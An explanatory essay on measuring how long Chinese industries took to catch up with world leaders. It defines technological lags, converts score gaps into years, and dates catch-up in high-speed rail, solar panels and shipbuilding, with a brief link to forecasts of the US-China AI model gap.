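# Measuring how long Chinese industries took to move from imitation to leadership

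## What a technological lag is and two ways to state it

A technological lag is the time by which a follower trails the world's best in some technology. If the leading chipmaker introduced a manufacturing process in 2015 and a second country's firms mastered it in 2020, that country was five years behind in 2020. Economists use such lags to describe how latecomer countries catch up with an industry's leaders and sometimes displace them. In steel, for example, American firms dominated in the first half of the twentieth century, Japanese firms replaced them in the 1970s, and Korean firms have challenged the Japanese since the 1980s (Lee and Malerba, 2017, *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*). Chinese firms have followed a similar path in many industries, starting with copies of foreign products and, in some, eventually taking the lead.

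How many years that took is a harder question than it looks, partly because "years behind" can mean several different lengths of time.

### Frontier, latecomer, imitation, leadership

The frontier is the best performance anyone in the world has achieved, or the newest product anyone has made, by a given date. It is defined for a technology, not a company. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, define long-run progress by the record-breaking performances in a whole field rather than by the results of one firm or one product generation.

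A latecomer is a country or firm that enters an industry after others have established themselves there. Many latecomers begin with imitation, making their own version of an existing product. McKern's *China is showing a flair for world leadership in innovation*, which draws on three years of research on Chinese private companies, describes three phases: copying until the product was "fit for purpose", reaching world standard as followers, and looking for new knowledge. Imitation and innovation are hard to separate at every stage. Lee and Malerba point out that a latecomer can't simply clone the pioneer, because management and organisation are harder to copy than the product and have to suit local conditions.

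Catch-up is the narrowing of the distance to the leaders, and here the definitions start to diverge. Lee and Malerba mean the gap in global market share. Four years later the same two economists, in Malerba and Lee (2021), *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers*, meant the gap in capabilities. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *What makes a successful industry-level catch-up?*, accept either, and argue that the two can come years apart: in LED lighting, they write, Asian latecomers had caught up in market share while still having a long way to go in technology. (The figure they cite, a 24% Asian share of the general lighting market in 2011, seems to describe where people bought lamps rather than who made them, so it is weak support for a point that is probably right.)

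Leadership has the same double meaning. Lee and Malerba say a country leads when it has both a commanding position in the world market and superior technology, production or marketing. They judge this from market shares and the opinions of industry experts, because an industry's boundaries can shift so much over the decades that market shares alone are misleading. In flash memory chips, for example, Samsung took the market lead from Toshiba, but Toshiba remained the second-largest producer and seemed to have kept a comparable ability to develop new chips. Shin (2015) found it hard to tell whether technological leadership had passed to Samsung, and chose to study market leadership because it was easier to observe.

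Lee and Malerba divide the standard course of events into entry, gradual catch-up, forging ahead and, eventually, falling behind a newer challenger. Some latecomers never forge ahead. Ireland's software industry began to catch up with the American one but did not take the lead, a pattern Lee and Malerba call "aborted" catch-up.

### Catch-up time and lag in an invented industry

Catch-up time is the number of years a country takes to go from entering an industry to leading it. A lag is how far the country is behind the frontier on a given date. People often confuse the two.

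Suppose a follower enters an industry in 1990 with a product that matches the frontier of 1975. By 2000 it has reached the frontier of 1990, by 2010 the frontier of 2005, and in 2020 it matches the leader. Its lag is fifteen years on entry, ten in 2000, five in 2010 and zero in 2020. If matching the leader counts as leadership, its catch-up time is thirty years. The start and end dates are much harder to choose in a real industry.

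In 2000, the follower is where the frontier was in 1990. Its backward-looking lag, the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level, is therefore ten years. Its forward-looking lag is the time it will need to reach the frontier of 2000. The follower makes one and a half years' worth of the leader's progress each year, so it needs 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7 years, and arrives in 2006.

The forward-looking lag is shorter than ten years because the follower is making the same progress faster than the leader did. But when the follower reaches the leader's 2000 level, in 2006, the leader has advanced for another 6.7 years. The ten-year lag shrinks by only half a year per year, so the follower needs twenty years from 2000 to catch up. An observer in 2000 could therefore correctly say that the follower was ten years behind, that it would reach the leader's current level in under seven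 years, or that it would catch up in twenty.

| Year | Frontier year that the first follower matches | Its backward-looking lag | Its forward-looking lag | Second follower's lag, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1975 | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 2000 | 1990 | 10 years | 6.7 years | 5 years |
| 2010 | 2005 | 5 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 2020 | 2020 | 0 | 0 | 5 years |

The second follower in the table also enters in 1990, only five years behind, and then improves exactly as fast as the leader, so it is still five years behind in 2000, 2010 and 2020. Its products get better every year, but it never catches up. An observer in 2020 can report only that its catch-up time exceeds thirty years, which makes this an unfinished case (statisticians call it right-censored). In 2000 this follower looks like the stronger of the two. In 2010 both have a backward-looking lag of five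 years, and an observer couldn't tell from that number that one of them will be level with the leader in a decade and the other won't.

The backward-looking lag has a large practical advantage because it can already be measured in 2000. The forward-looking lag of 6.7 years is a forecast that holds only if the follower keeps up its pace. The follower would need ten years if it slowed to the leader's pace in 2000, and a little over three if it doubled its own. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a newsletter article that uses the same two terms, notes that "the gap" usually means the backward-looking lag because it can be measured without a forecast. Every forward-looking lag can eventually be measured too. The backward-looking lag of ten years in 2000 is also the forward-looking lag in 1990, because the follower took those ten years to reach the 1990 frontier.

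Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) computed backward-looking lags for whole countries in *World Technology Usage Lags*. For a given country, technology and year, they counted the years since the United States last used the technology as intensively as that country did. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Where the American figures contained no exact match, the economists estimated the date by drawing a straight line between the two nearest observations.

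These lags measure the use of a technology, so Spain could close its lag in computers without ever building one. They are also measured against the United States, and a fixed benchmark country represents the frontier well only while it leads. Many of the lags for mobile phones in 2002 came out as zero because the United States was not the leading user.

### Turning a gap in score into a gap in time

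Many comparisons give a score instead of a number of years, such as "the follower is at 80% of the leader's level". On a graph of performance against time, this gap is the vertical distance between the two curves at one date, while a lag is the horizontal distance between them at one level of performance. Converting the score into a lag requires knowing how steep the leader's curve is.

Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, worked out the conversion. Suppose that the leader's performance grows at a constant rate. The follower's level today is the level that the leader had some years ago, and over those years the leader's performance has multiplied by the ratio between the two. Taking the natural logarithm of that ratio and dividing by the leader's growth rate gives the number of years:

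backward-looking lag = ln(leader's level ÷ follower's level) ÷ leader's growth rate

The forward-looking lag uses the follower's future growth rate instead of the leader's. The divisor for the time until the two are level is the follower's rate minus the leader's, so that time is defined only if the follower grows faster.

If a follower is at 80% of the leader's level, the ratio of leader to follower is 1.25, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.22. The follower is then ten years behind if the leader improves by 2.2% a year, but only one year behind if the leader improves by 22% a year. A lag in years can also be converted back to a percentage. The invented follower of 2000, with its ten-year lag, would score 80% in the slow industry and about 11% in the fast one.

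Real technologies differ by more than that. Singh and colleagues estimated improvement rates from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for a branch of network software. Under the formula, a score of 80% means a lag of almost twelve years at the first rate and about five weeks at the second. These extremes may be unreliable, because Singh and colleagues inferred most of their rates from patent citation patterns, using a method fitted to only 30 technologies with measured performance. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites a narrower range, 3% to 65% a year, for 28 technologies whose performance researchers had tracked directly. Across that range, a score of 80% could still mean a lag of anywhere from about four months to more than seven years.

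A South Korean government assessment provides a check on the formula. It put China in 2024 at 86.8% of the American level and 2.1 years behind, and South Korea at 82.8% and 2.8 years behind, according to Suo Yanqi's report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Both pairs imply a leader that improves by 6.7% a year. The match is so close that the years and the percentages may not be independent estimates.

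On some scales, the leader gains a roughly fixed number of points each year instead of a fixed percentage. The lag is then the difference in points divided by the leader's yearly gain. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-point deficit is therefore a lag of six months at the faster rate, or 14 months at the slower one.

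Because the leader's speed matters so much, a score gap and a time gap can even move in opposite directions. Sicherl's own example is hourly pay in Finnish manufacturing, with men as the leader. In 1976 men earned 37% more than women, and women's pay had reached the level of men's pay seven years before. By 1981 the difference was down to 31%, but the lag had grown to eleven years. Men's real wages had almost stopped rising, so women were still working through pay levels that men had passed around 1970. (The formula breaks down here, since it would divide by a growth rate of about zero. Sicherl read the lags off the dated wage tables instead, which is the better method wherever such tables exist.)

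When the leader improves slowly, a small difference in score can also mean a long lag in time. Sicherl (2013), in *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU*, found that women's life expectancy in 2010 was 7.7% higher than men's, but men had just reached the level that women reached in 1983, a lag of 27 years.

Unlike a percentage gap, a lag stated in dates also stays the same when someone redraws the performance scale. If a score of 80 becomes 95 and 100 stays at 100, the follower appears to have closed most of the gap, but the years in which each side first reached a given performance do not change.

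### Five kinds of evidence, and why AI forecasters want them

Researchers who try to date China's rise in an industry use five kinds of indicator. Market share data show the year in which a country's firms began to outsell all others. Export statistics show whether a country sells goods that few others can make, and how much of the value in those goods it creates at home. Researchers can search patent records for ideas that appeared first in one country and were taken up by later inventors. They can also calculate a lag by comparing the dates when countries first launched a product or reached a new product generation, such as a new chip process or a larger size of display panel. Finally, experts can estimate the lag directly, as 2,722 specialists did in the 2023 survey in Asia Business Daily's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US*, which sets the leading country at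 100% and zero years and gives the others a percentage and a lag in years.

People who forecast Chinese AI look to older industries because AI's own history is too short. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, so its record shows lags but no completed catch-up. A lag of several months can also coexist with a small gap in scores, such as the 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. Forecasters therefore need to assume how fast the follower will move from here. Older industries give them at least a range of speeds to start from, because some Chinese firms in those industries have gone from entry to leadership and others have stalled.

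## Choosing the start date and the date of leadership

Measuring catch-up time requires a start date and an end date, and most industries have several possible dates for each. China's high-speed trains caught up in less than a year by one pair of dates and in about 25 years by another, even when everyone agrees on when each event happened. The best way to avoid choosing dates that give a convenient answer is to decide four things in order before looking at the dates: which industry, whose firms, what counts as entry and what counts as leadership.

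### The industry and the firms

An industry should be defined narrowly enough that its products compete with one another. *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, from the American think tank ITIF, lists the leading producers in ten broad industries in 2020. It groups trains with ships and aircraft under "other transportation", where the United States led with 34.5% of world output. Anyone who used that group to date China's rise in high-speed trains would wrongly conclude that it had not happened.

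Even "high-speed rail" is too broad, because it covers laying track, building trains, signalling and running the service. A country can lead in one of these and buy the others abroad. The definition also needs a minimum speed. The International Union of Railways requires 250 km/h on new track or 200 km/h on existing track, according to ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021). In its study of the Chinese network, the World Bank counts lines with services above 200 km/h.

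The next decision is whether to count only Chinese-owned firms or everything made in China. The difference is large for cars. China became the biggest maker of passenger cars in 2009, but the leading producers there were joint ventures that Volkswagen and General Motors ran with Chinese state firms. Li and Lazonick (2022) write in *China's Development Path* that the Chinese partners had limited success in mastering the technology because the foreign companies kept control and shut Chinese engineers out of the work that could have taught them most.

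Production on Chinese soil is the right unit for questions about jobs or supply. Ownership is a better unit for measuring the move from imitation to leadership, because the question is what Chinese firms learned to do. But ownership can be ambiguous. Kawasaki, which makes Japanese bullet trains, set up an engineering venture with the Chinese train maker Sifang in which two Japanese partners together held 50% and two Chinese partners held the other 50% (Kawasaki, *Joint Venture for Rolling Stock Engineering Company in China*, 2005). Bombardier, a Canadian company, announced that its Chinese joint venture would supply 80 trains with a top speed of 380 km/h, and put its own share of the contract at about half the value.

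Firms can also advance by acquiring other companies. In March 2017 a Chinese company bought a German firm that was one of the world's five largest makers of train wheelsets, according to Caixin's *Train Wheel-Maker Deal Puts Chinese Firm on Track to Break Monopoly* (2017). A count by ownership would show a sudden advance in Chinese wheel-making when the deal closed, before anyone in China had learned to make better wheels. A workable rule is to count a product as Chinese if a Chinese-controlled firm designed it, and to exclude designs obtained through a licence or an acquisition.

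### The start event

First production is the most natural start date because it is when a firm enters the industry. But early products are often prototypes or failures, so they leave few records and later histories tend to skip them.

A first licence or joint venture is easier to date because there is a contract, and it marks the beginning of organised imitation. But domestic firms may have been working on the product for years by then, and the car ventures show that a contract doesn't guarantee much learning. Even one deal can have several dates. China's Ministry of Railways opened bidding for foreign high-speed trains on 17 June 2004 and had announced the winners by 30 August, as DW's *Germany Loses out in Chinese Railway Upgrade* (2004) reported. Kawasaki dates its own order to 20 October, and the venture with Sifang followed in February 2005. The eight months between the first and last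 of these dates matter much more if catching up took four years than if it took fourteen.

The launch of a national programme is the easiest start date to find, and a programme that covers many industries gives them all the same one. But governments launch programmes at every stage of an industry's development. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan China unveiled in 2015, included rail among its ten target industries, even though the country's first 350 km/h line had opened seven years earlier.

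First production seems the best default start date. It should count even if the attempt failed, because failed attempts are part of the time an industry took to catch up. The licence date is also worth reporting, since the years between the two dates show how long firms tried on their own.

### The test of leadership

The simplest test is whether a country has become the largest producer. Output figures exist for most industries and most years, but a country can produce the most while using foreign designs. Parity with the best product is closer to what most people mean by catching up, and researchers can often date it from specifications or test results. But they have to choose which attribute to compare in advance, because a train can match the world's fastest and still be noisier or less reliable.

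Being first to market is a stricter test, since a firm cannot copy a product that does not exist yet. ITIF prefers a version of this test that asks whether a country's firms are gaining market share with products that are new, or nearly new, to the world. The market-share condition is sensible because it excludes new products that don't sell. Some people instead call an economy innovative if it does well in advanced industries, even by copying, and others if it scores well on patents and research spending.

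Foreign firms copying Chinese ones may be the most convincing sign of leadership, because firms have a commercial interest in knowing who is ahead. But this sign comes late and is very hard to date, since firms rarely admit to copying. Copying is hard to prove even when the original seller alleges it, as in the dispute over China's own trains, described below.

These tests can give different answers for the same industry, so some researchers apply them separately. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) judged the plan separately on dependence on imports, dependence on foreign firms, global competitiveness and technological leadership. It found that Chinese firms were globally competitive in high-speed rail, but that in car antennas and telematics (communication systems built into vehicles) China had become largely self-sufficient without becoming competitive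 abroad. Anyone who adopts Lee and Malerba's two-part definition of leadership should use the date when the second part was met.

Researchers need to choose the rules for setting the start date and the date of leadership before they see the dates themselves. Four possible starts and five possible ends give twenty catch-up times for a single industry, and someone who has seen all twenty can always pick one that suits their argument. For a famous case such as high-speed rail, everyone already knows roughly what happened, so the remaining safeguard is to apply the same rules to every other industry in the comparison.

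### High-speed rail, dated several ways

Applied to rail, the rule covers trains that Chinese-controlled firms designed for at least 250 km/h. The clock starts when such a firm first built one, and stops when a Chinese design ran in regular service at least as fast as any other wheeled train in the world. (The wording excludes magnetic levitation, which China tried on a short airport line in Shanghai.)

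*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) dates the start of state planning for high-speed rail to the early 1990s. Chinese engineers first tried to build the trains themselves. In 2003 they were testing a train called China Star in the northeast, according to Caixin's *Railroaded into a Fast-Train Technology Trap* (2012). China opened its first stretch of high-speed test line the same year.

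The ministry then turned to imports. In 2004 it invited foreign firms to bid for 200 trains capable of 200 km/h, on condition that they assembled them through local ventures and handed over technology for brakes and control networks, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Barrett (2014) writes in *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* that the finished trains had to carry a Chinese brand. Kawasaki's contract for 60 trains shows how the learning was supposed to work. Three would arrive complete from Japan, Chinese workers would assemble another six, and Sifang would manufacture the remaining 51 with the transferred technology. Siemens lost the first round after asking a very high price, but in 2005 it accepted harsher terms and won an order for 60 trains capable of 300 km/h.

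The contracts gave Chinese engineers blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training and a role in adapting the foreign prototypes to Chinese conditions. They did not include the design principles or the data behind them. The engineers learned "the how but not the why", as Lin and colleagues put it, and had to reverse-engineer a train before they could design a new version.

In February 2008 the railway and science ministries agreed on a plan to develop trains for 350 km/h and above, with Chinese intellectual property. The first 350 km/h line, from Beijing to Tianjin, opened that August. China's fastest trains at the time were the CRH3C, which used Siemens technology, and Sifang's faster versions of the Kawasaki train. Sifang's CRH380A, which China presented as its own design, entered service in 2010. After a fatal crash in 2011 the railways cut their top speeds, and trains returned to 350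 km/h only in September 2017, with a new model called Fuxing. Fortune (2017) called this the world's fastest train service.

By the end of 2017 China had over 25,000 km of high-speed line, 66% of the world total. By the end of 2025 it had 50,400 km, or about 70%, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026). Exports came more slowly. Chinese contractors completed their first high-speed line abroad, in Turkey, in 2014 (China Daily, 2019), but the export was construction work, not trains.

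The next model, the CR450, would also pass the first-to-market test. It is designed to carry passengers at 400 km/h, whereas Japan's experimental ALFA-X is meant for 360 km/h and most services elsewhere run at 300 to 350 km/h, according to Railway News' *China CR450 Completes 453 km/h Tests for 400 km/h 2026 Design*. China's railway operator declared the design final on 5 December 2026. The train is not yet in passenger service, and it still needs a type certificate and a manufacturing licence before mass production, People's Daily (2026) reported.

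The table gives the number of years between each start date and each end date. It uses 1992 for "the early 1990s", which could be off by a year or two either way.

| End event | From state planning (about 1992) | From tests of a domestic train (2003) | From the import contracts (2004) | From the joint plan (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 350 km/h line (2008) | 16 | 5 | 4 | under 1 |
| First line built abroad (2014) | 22 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
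| Two-thirds of the world's network (2017 or earlier) | at most 25 | at most 14 | at most 13 | at most 9 |
| Fuxing trains at 350 km/h (2017) | 25 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Passenger service at 400 km/h (not by December 2026) | over 34 | over 23 | over 22 | over 18 |

The rule gives an interval of fourteen years, from the China Star tests to the Fuxing. This is a minimum, because work on the China Star began before the tests. The case in the bottom row is unfinished.

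### The dispute over independent design

The fourteen-year figure also depends on when Chinese trains stopped being foreign designs. If Sifang's trains of 2007 to 2010 were already independent designs, the catch-up time falls to between five and seven years.

The president of CSR, Sifang's parent company, claimed that CSR had independently developed trains for 350 km/h and begun producing them in December 2007. CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki the following year. When Kawasaki objected, the ministry replied that Chinese engineers had reworked the technology so thoroughly that the product was now distinctively Chinese. They had certainly reworked it a lot. A train built for 200 km/h needs substantial changes to reach 350, and the joint plan of 2008 brought in 25 universities and nearly 10 billion yuan, according to Barrett.

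The foreign firms regarded the Chinese trains as copies. Kawasaki accused China of patent theft and believed that its contract limited use of the technology to China. An Alstom executive said in 2010 that about 90% of the technology in use came from foreign partnerships or equipment. When the ministry ordered 140 trains for 350 km/h from Sifang in October 2009, Railway News' *China Buys Kawasaki Heavy Ind. Bullet Trains* (2009) still reported that they would use Kawasaki's technology. According to Fortune (2013), the Japanese were angriest that CSR had patented remarkably similar technology and now wanted to sell it to the rest of the world as Chinese. Kawasaki dropped its legal case before any ruling.

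Both sides were competing for the same export orders, so neither is impartial. Lin and colleagues offer more detached evidence. Patent applications rose by 42% in the cities and technical fields that received the foreign technology. The effect was larger for utility models, a Chinese type of patent for smaller technical improvements, than for full invention patents. This is consistent with Chinese engineers inventing things, but mostly improvements to someone else's design.

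The Fuxing is therefore a safer end date than the CRH380A, though not a perfect one. CRRC's *Fuxing EMU Reaches Yan’an as China’s High-Speed Rail Mileage Exceeds 50,000 km* (2026) describes a current version as independently developed, with full Chinese intellectual property rights, but the train's maker is CRRC itself, a state company formed when CSR merged with its main domestic rival. In 2021 ITIF still judged CRRC less innovative than its European and Japanese competitors, based on research spending and patents. However, ITIF was also urging governments to keep CRRC out of their markets, and a company can spend less on research and still run the fastest trains. The year 2017 is best read as the date of parity with the best product in speed, and it is doubtful that it marks leadership in Lee and Malerba's fuller sense.

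### Late starts and imported parts

The easiest way to make this catch-up look fast is to choose a later start date. Counting from the joint plan of 2008 instead of the China Star tests cuts the time to the Fuxing from fourteen years to nine, and counting from Made in China 2025 cuts it to two. But the engineers who took the Kawasaki and Siemens trains apart already had some technical ability, which is a reason to use the earlier date even if the China Star itself led nowhere. A ministry spokesman did say that China might have needed more than a decade to catch up with domestic technology alone, but Lin and colleagues note that firms which receive foreign technology have usually built up considerable technical ability beforehand. They also found that patenting by outside firms rose much more in cities whose universities were already strong in the relevant fields.

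A late start date is even more misleading in a comparison between industries. Measuring trains from the 2008 plan and cars from the first Volkswagen venture in 1984 would make the train makers look like much faster learners, partly because of the choice of starting event.

The other common error is to treat scale as leadership while key parts still come from abroad. The length of a network shows how much railway a country has bought, not whether its firms could have built the trains alone. An article on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website, which appears from its contents to date from about late 2014, reported that the first Chinese high-speed trains with homegrown traction and network control had entered their last phase of trials. *Chinese bearing giant rides with railway boom* (Dai, 2017) reported that Chinese train makers were still relying on imported bearings in January 2017.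 That spring, a Sino-Italian manufacturer had a near-monopoly on wheelsets for high-speed carriages in China. China had two-thirds of the world's high-speed lines that year, but its trains still depended on foreign suppliers for some of these parts.

CRRC's share of the home market, about 95% in 2021, is no better evidence of technical leadership. A European industry association judged that only 17% of the Chinese rail market was open to foreign firms in 2017–2019, down from 63% in 2009–2011, so the share partly reflects restrictions on foreign competitors.

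Imported parts don't by themselves rule out leadership. Every large train maker buys components from specialist suppliers, and buying a part because it is cheaper abroad is no sign of weakness. An imported part counts against leadership if few firms can make it and Chinese makers could not replace it if the supplier stopped selling. There are now fewer such parts. Boullenois and colleagues include high-speed rail brakes among the products in which Chinese firms have broken into a field that foreign firms used to dominate, and the railway operator told China Daily in 2026 that the CR450 project had promoted the use of domestic wheelsets, pantographs (the arms that collect current from the overhead wire) and steel for the wheel frames. If leadership requires Chinese versions of all such parts, 2017 is too early an end date. If the CR450 turns out to be the first train that qualifies, the catch-up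 time from the China Star tests is at least 23 years instead of 14.

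## Dating catch-up by market share

Of the five indicators, market share is the easiest to date because annual output figures exist for most industries. But an industry can lead in market share long before it leads in technology. China became the largest maker of solar cells in 2007, but no Chinese company held the efficiency record for silicon cells until 2022. The length of this gap depends on the industry and on several choices about what to count.

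### What to count and where to set the threshold

Market share differs depending on whether it is measured by output, sales or exports. Output is the best recorded, but it includes goods that end up in warehouses. Exports leave out everything sold at home and count the value of foreign parts as the exporting country's own, a problem large enough to treat separately.

The next choice is whether to measure market share by volume or by value. Solar panels can be counted in megawatts and ships in tons, but then a ton of a simple ship counts as much as a ton of a complicated one. Measuring by value corrects for this, and a firm that wins customers by cutting prices gains less share by value than by volume. But value shares move with exchange rates. If the yuan rises against the dollar, China's share of world output in dollars rises too, even if its factories produce no more than before.

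China is often the largest buyer of a product as well as its largest maker, so it is worth calculating the share outside China too:

share outside China = (Chinese output − Chinese goods sold in China) ÷ (world output − all goods sold in China)

The date of catch-up is the year in which the share crosses a threshold. The usual threshold is first place, but a country can be first with under 30% if its rivals are small. Half the world market is stricter, since it means outselling everyone else combined. The share should also stay above the threshold for a few years. The shipping publication Riviera reported that China's share of new ship orders fell from 72% in the first half of 2024 to 52% in the first half of 2025, so a date based on a single half-year could be far off.

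### The location quotient and the Hamilton Index

A big country has a big share of most things. The location quotient corrects for size by dividing an industry's share of the country's economy by its share of the world economy:

location quotient = (industry's output in the country ÷ country's GDP) ÷ (industry's world output ÷ world GDP)

A location quotient of 1 means that a country produces as much as the size of its economy would predict. ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) applies this measure to ten advanced industries in 39 countries, using OECD figures for 1995 to 2022. The figures measure value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the inputs it bought. In 2022 the ten industries made up 15.8% of China's economy and 11.6% of the world's, so China's location quotient was 15.8 ÷ 11.6, or 1.36. Dividing China's share of world output in these industries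 (24.9%) by its share of the world economy (about 18.3%) gives the same result.

| Industry, 2022 | China's share of world output | China's location quotient | Largest producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic metals | 42.1% | 2.31 | China |
| Electrical equipment | 38.5% | 2.11 | China |
| Machinery and equipment | 33.4% | 1.83 | China |
| Chemicals | 28.2% | 1.54 | China |
| Fabricated metals | 26.7% | 1.45 | China |
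| Motor vehicles | 25.3% | 1.39 | China |
| Computers and electronics | 24.9% | 1.36 | China |
| Pharmaceuticals | 17.3% | 0.95 | United States |
| Other transport equipment | 14.2% | 0.78 | United States |
| IT and information services | 9.3% | 0.51 | United States |

China's share of the ten industries combined was 3.5% in 1995. By 2022 it was well above the United States' share of 22.3%. ITIF dates the overtaking to 2012 in one passage and 2013 in another, and to 2010 if IT services are excluded. The dates vary more for individual industries. China passed Japan in electrical equipment in 2007 but did not pass the United States in fabricated metals until 2016, and in three industries it had not taken the lead by the end of the data.

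The location quotient is useful for comparing countries of different sizes but is a poor tool for dating catch-up. It shows, for instance, that China's 17.3% of world pharmaceutical output is slightly less than expected for an economy of its size. But China's overall quotient was already about 1.24 in 1995, when the country made 3.5% of the world's advanced goods and was not considered a leader in them. From 2013 to 2022 the quotient fell by 0.21 while China's share of world output rose, because the rest of the Chinese economy was growing even faster. Treating a quotient above 1 as leadership would therefore imply that China had caught up before 1995 and had been declining for a decade.

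As with high-speed trains, the broad category of "other transport equipment" hides China's lead in ships. China has only 14.2% of the category, because American aircraft makers are so large, but its yards build more than half of the world's ships by tonnage.

### Solar panels

A solar cell turns light into electricity, and a module is the finished panel of connected cells. Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition* lists the output of both by country and year. China made 3 megawatts of cells in 2000, about 1% of the world total. In 2006 it made little more than a third as much as Japan, but in 2007 it more than tripled its output and became the largest producer.

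| Year | China's share of cells | China's share of modules | China's share of modules outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 14% | no figures | no figures |
| 2007 | 29% | 33% | 33% |
| 2008 | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| 2009 | 41% | 45% | 44% |
| 2010 | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| 2011 | 60% | 62% | 59% |
| 2012 | 61% | 65% | 61% |
| 2013 | 60% | 64% | 50% |

The last column subtracts the panels installed in China from both Chinese and world output. It assumes all those panels were Chinese-made and ignores unsold stock.

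China already led in solar modules in 2007, when the module figures start, so its lead may have begun earlier. It passed half of world output in modules in 2010 and in cells in 2011. Excluding the Chinese market does not change the module date, because China made over 12,000 megawatts of modules in 2010 and installed only 500. The exclusion starts to matter in 2013, when Chinese installations tripled and China's share of the market outside its borders fell back to 50%.

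The choice of threshold matters more. China's share barely moved for several years after 2013. It was 67% in 2020, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, and had reached 86.4% by 2024 (pv magazine China, 2025). A threshold of 80% would date catch-up to between 2021 and 2024, at least fourteen years after China took first place in cells.

Technical records came late as well. In November 2022 the Chinese company LONGi set a laboratory record with a silicon cell that converted 26.81% of the light falling on it into electricity. This beat the 26.7% that the Japanese company Kaneka had reached in 2017, and it was the first time a Chinese company had held the record, according to TaiyangNews' *LONGi Breaks Long-Time Silicon Solar Cell Record*. Two months earlier LONGi had introduced a commercial panel that matched the efficiency of the long-time leader, the American brand SunPower,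 and delivered more power.

In 2023 LONGi also took the record for tandem cells, which add a layer of perovskite on top of the silicon. In April 2026 it announced that it had raised its silicon record to 28.13% (LONGi, 2026). Chinese institutions set nine certified records for cell efficiency in 2025 alone, according to IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, which suggests that LONGi is not an exception in China.

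The lead in production equipment is harder to date. According to EnergyTrend, Shi Zhengrong recalled that China had only four solar manufacturers when he returned from abroad to found the solar company Suntech. They relied on imported equipment, and some still used technology brought in during the 1980s. By 2022 the world's top ten suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all in China, according to IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. China must have taken the lead in equipment between then and 2022, quite possibly before it took the efficiency record.

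| Test of leadership in solar panels | Year | Years after first place in cells |
|---|---|---|
| First place in cells | 2007 | 0 |
| Half of the world's modules | 2010 | 3 |
| Half of the modules outside China | 2010 | 3 |
| Half of the world's cells | 2011 | 4 |
| All ten top equipment suppliers | 2022 or earlier | at most 15 |
| Record for silicon cells | 2022 | 15 |
| Record for tandem cells | 2023 | 16 |

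If Chinese firms entered the industry around 1985, they took about 22 years to catch up by output and 37 by the silicon record. The entry date could be off by several years, but that would change both figures equally, so the 15-year gap between them would stay the same.

### Shipbuilding

Ships differ from one another much more than solar panels do, so the choice of unit has a larger effect on measured market share. Deadweight tonnage measures how much weight a ship can carry, and gross tonnage measures its enclosed volume. Compensated gross tonnage adjusts gross tonnage for the work needed to build each type of ship, so a gas carrier counts for more than a bulk carrier of the same size.

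China has been in first place since 2010. Its industry ministry counted 2025 as the sixteenth year in a row, Macao News reported. How large the lead is depends on the unit:

| Unit, 2025 | China's share of ships delivered | China's share of new orders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ships | 38% | 70% |
| Deadweight tons | 56% | 69% |
| Gross tons | 53% | 66% |
| Compensated gross tons | over 50% | 63% |

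The deadweight figures come from the Chinese ministry, and the gross tonnage figures from the Japan Ship Exporters' Association. The 38% also comes from the association's database, which includes many small vessels built outside the three big shipbuilding countries. The 70% comes from the research firm Clarksons, which counted far fewer orders worldwide, so the two figures in the first row are not comparable.

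In the column for orders, China's share falls as the unit takes more account of how difficult ships are to build, because South Korea, in second place, builds larger and more complicated ships. Korean yards won orders for 247 ships in 2025, averaging 47,000 compensated gross tons each (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean shipbuilders focus on LNG carriers, naval ships to stay profitable* gives the totals). Chinese yards won 1,421, according to SunSirs' *China's Shipbuilders Secure 1,421 New Ship Orders in 2025* (2026), and theirs averaged 25,000.

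Measuring by value would lower China's share further, since Chinese yards charge less for the same type of ship. The OECD compared 1,777 orders placed between 2020 and 2024 and found that Chinese-built ships were nearly 10% cheaper among medium-sized container ships, about 14% cheaper among the largest product tankers and about 5% cheaper among carriers of liquefied natural gas, or LNG (OECD (2026)). If Chinese ships cost 10% less per gross ton across the board, China's 52.6% of the gross tonnage delivered in 2025 would be 50.0% of the value, and whether it had passed the halfway mark by then would depend on rounding. The true value share is probably lower, since Korean yards also build more of the expensive types.

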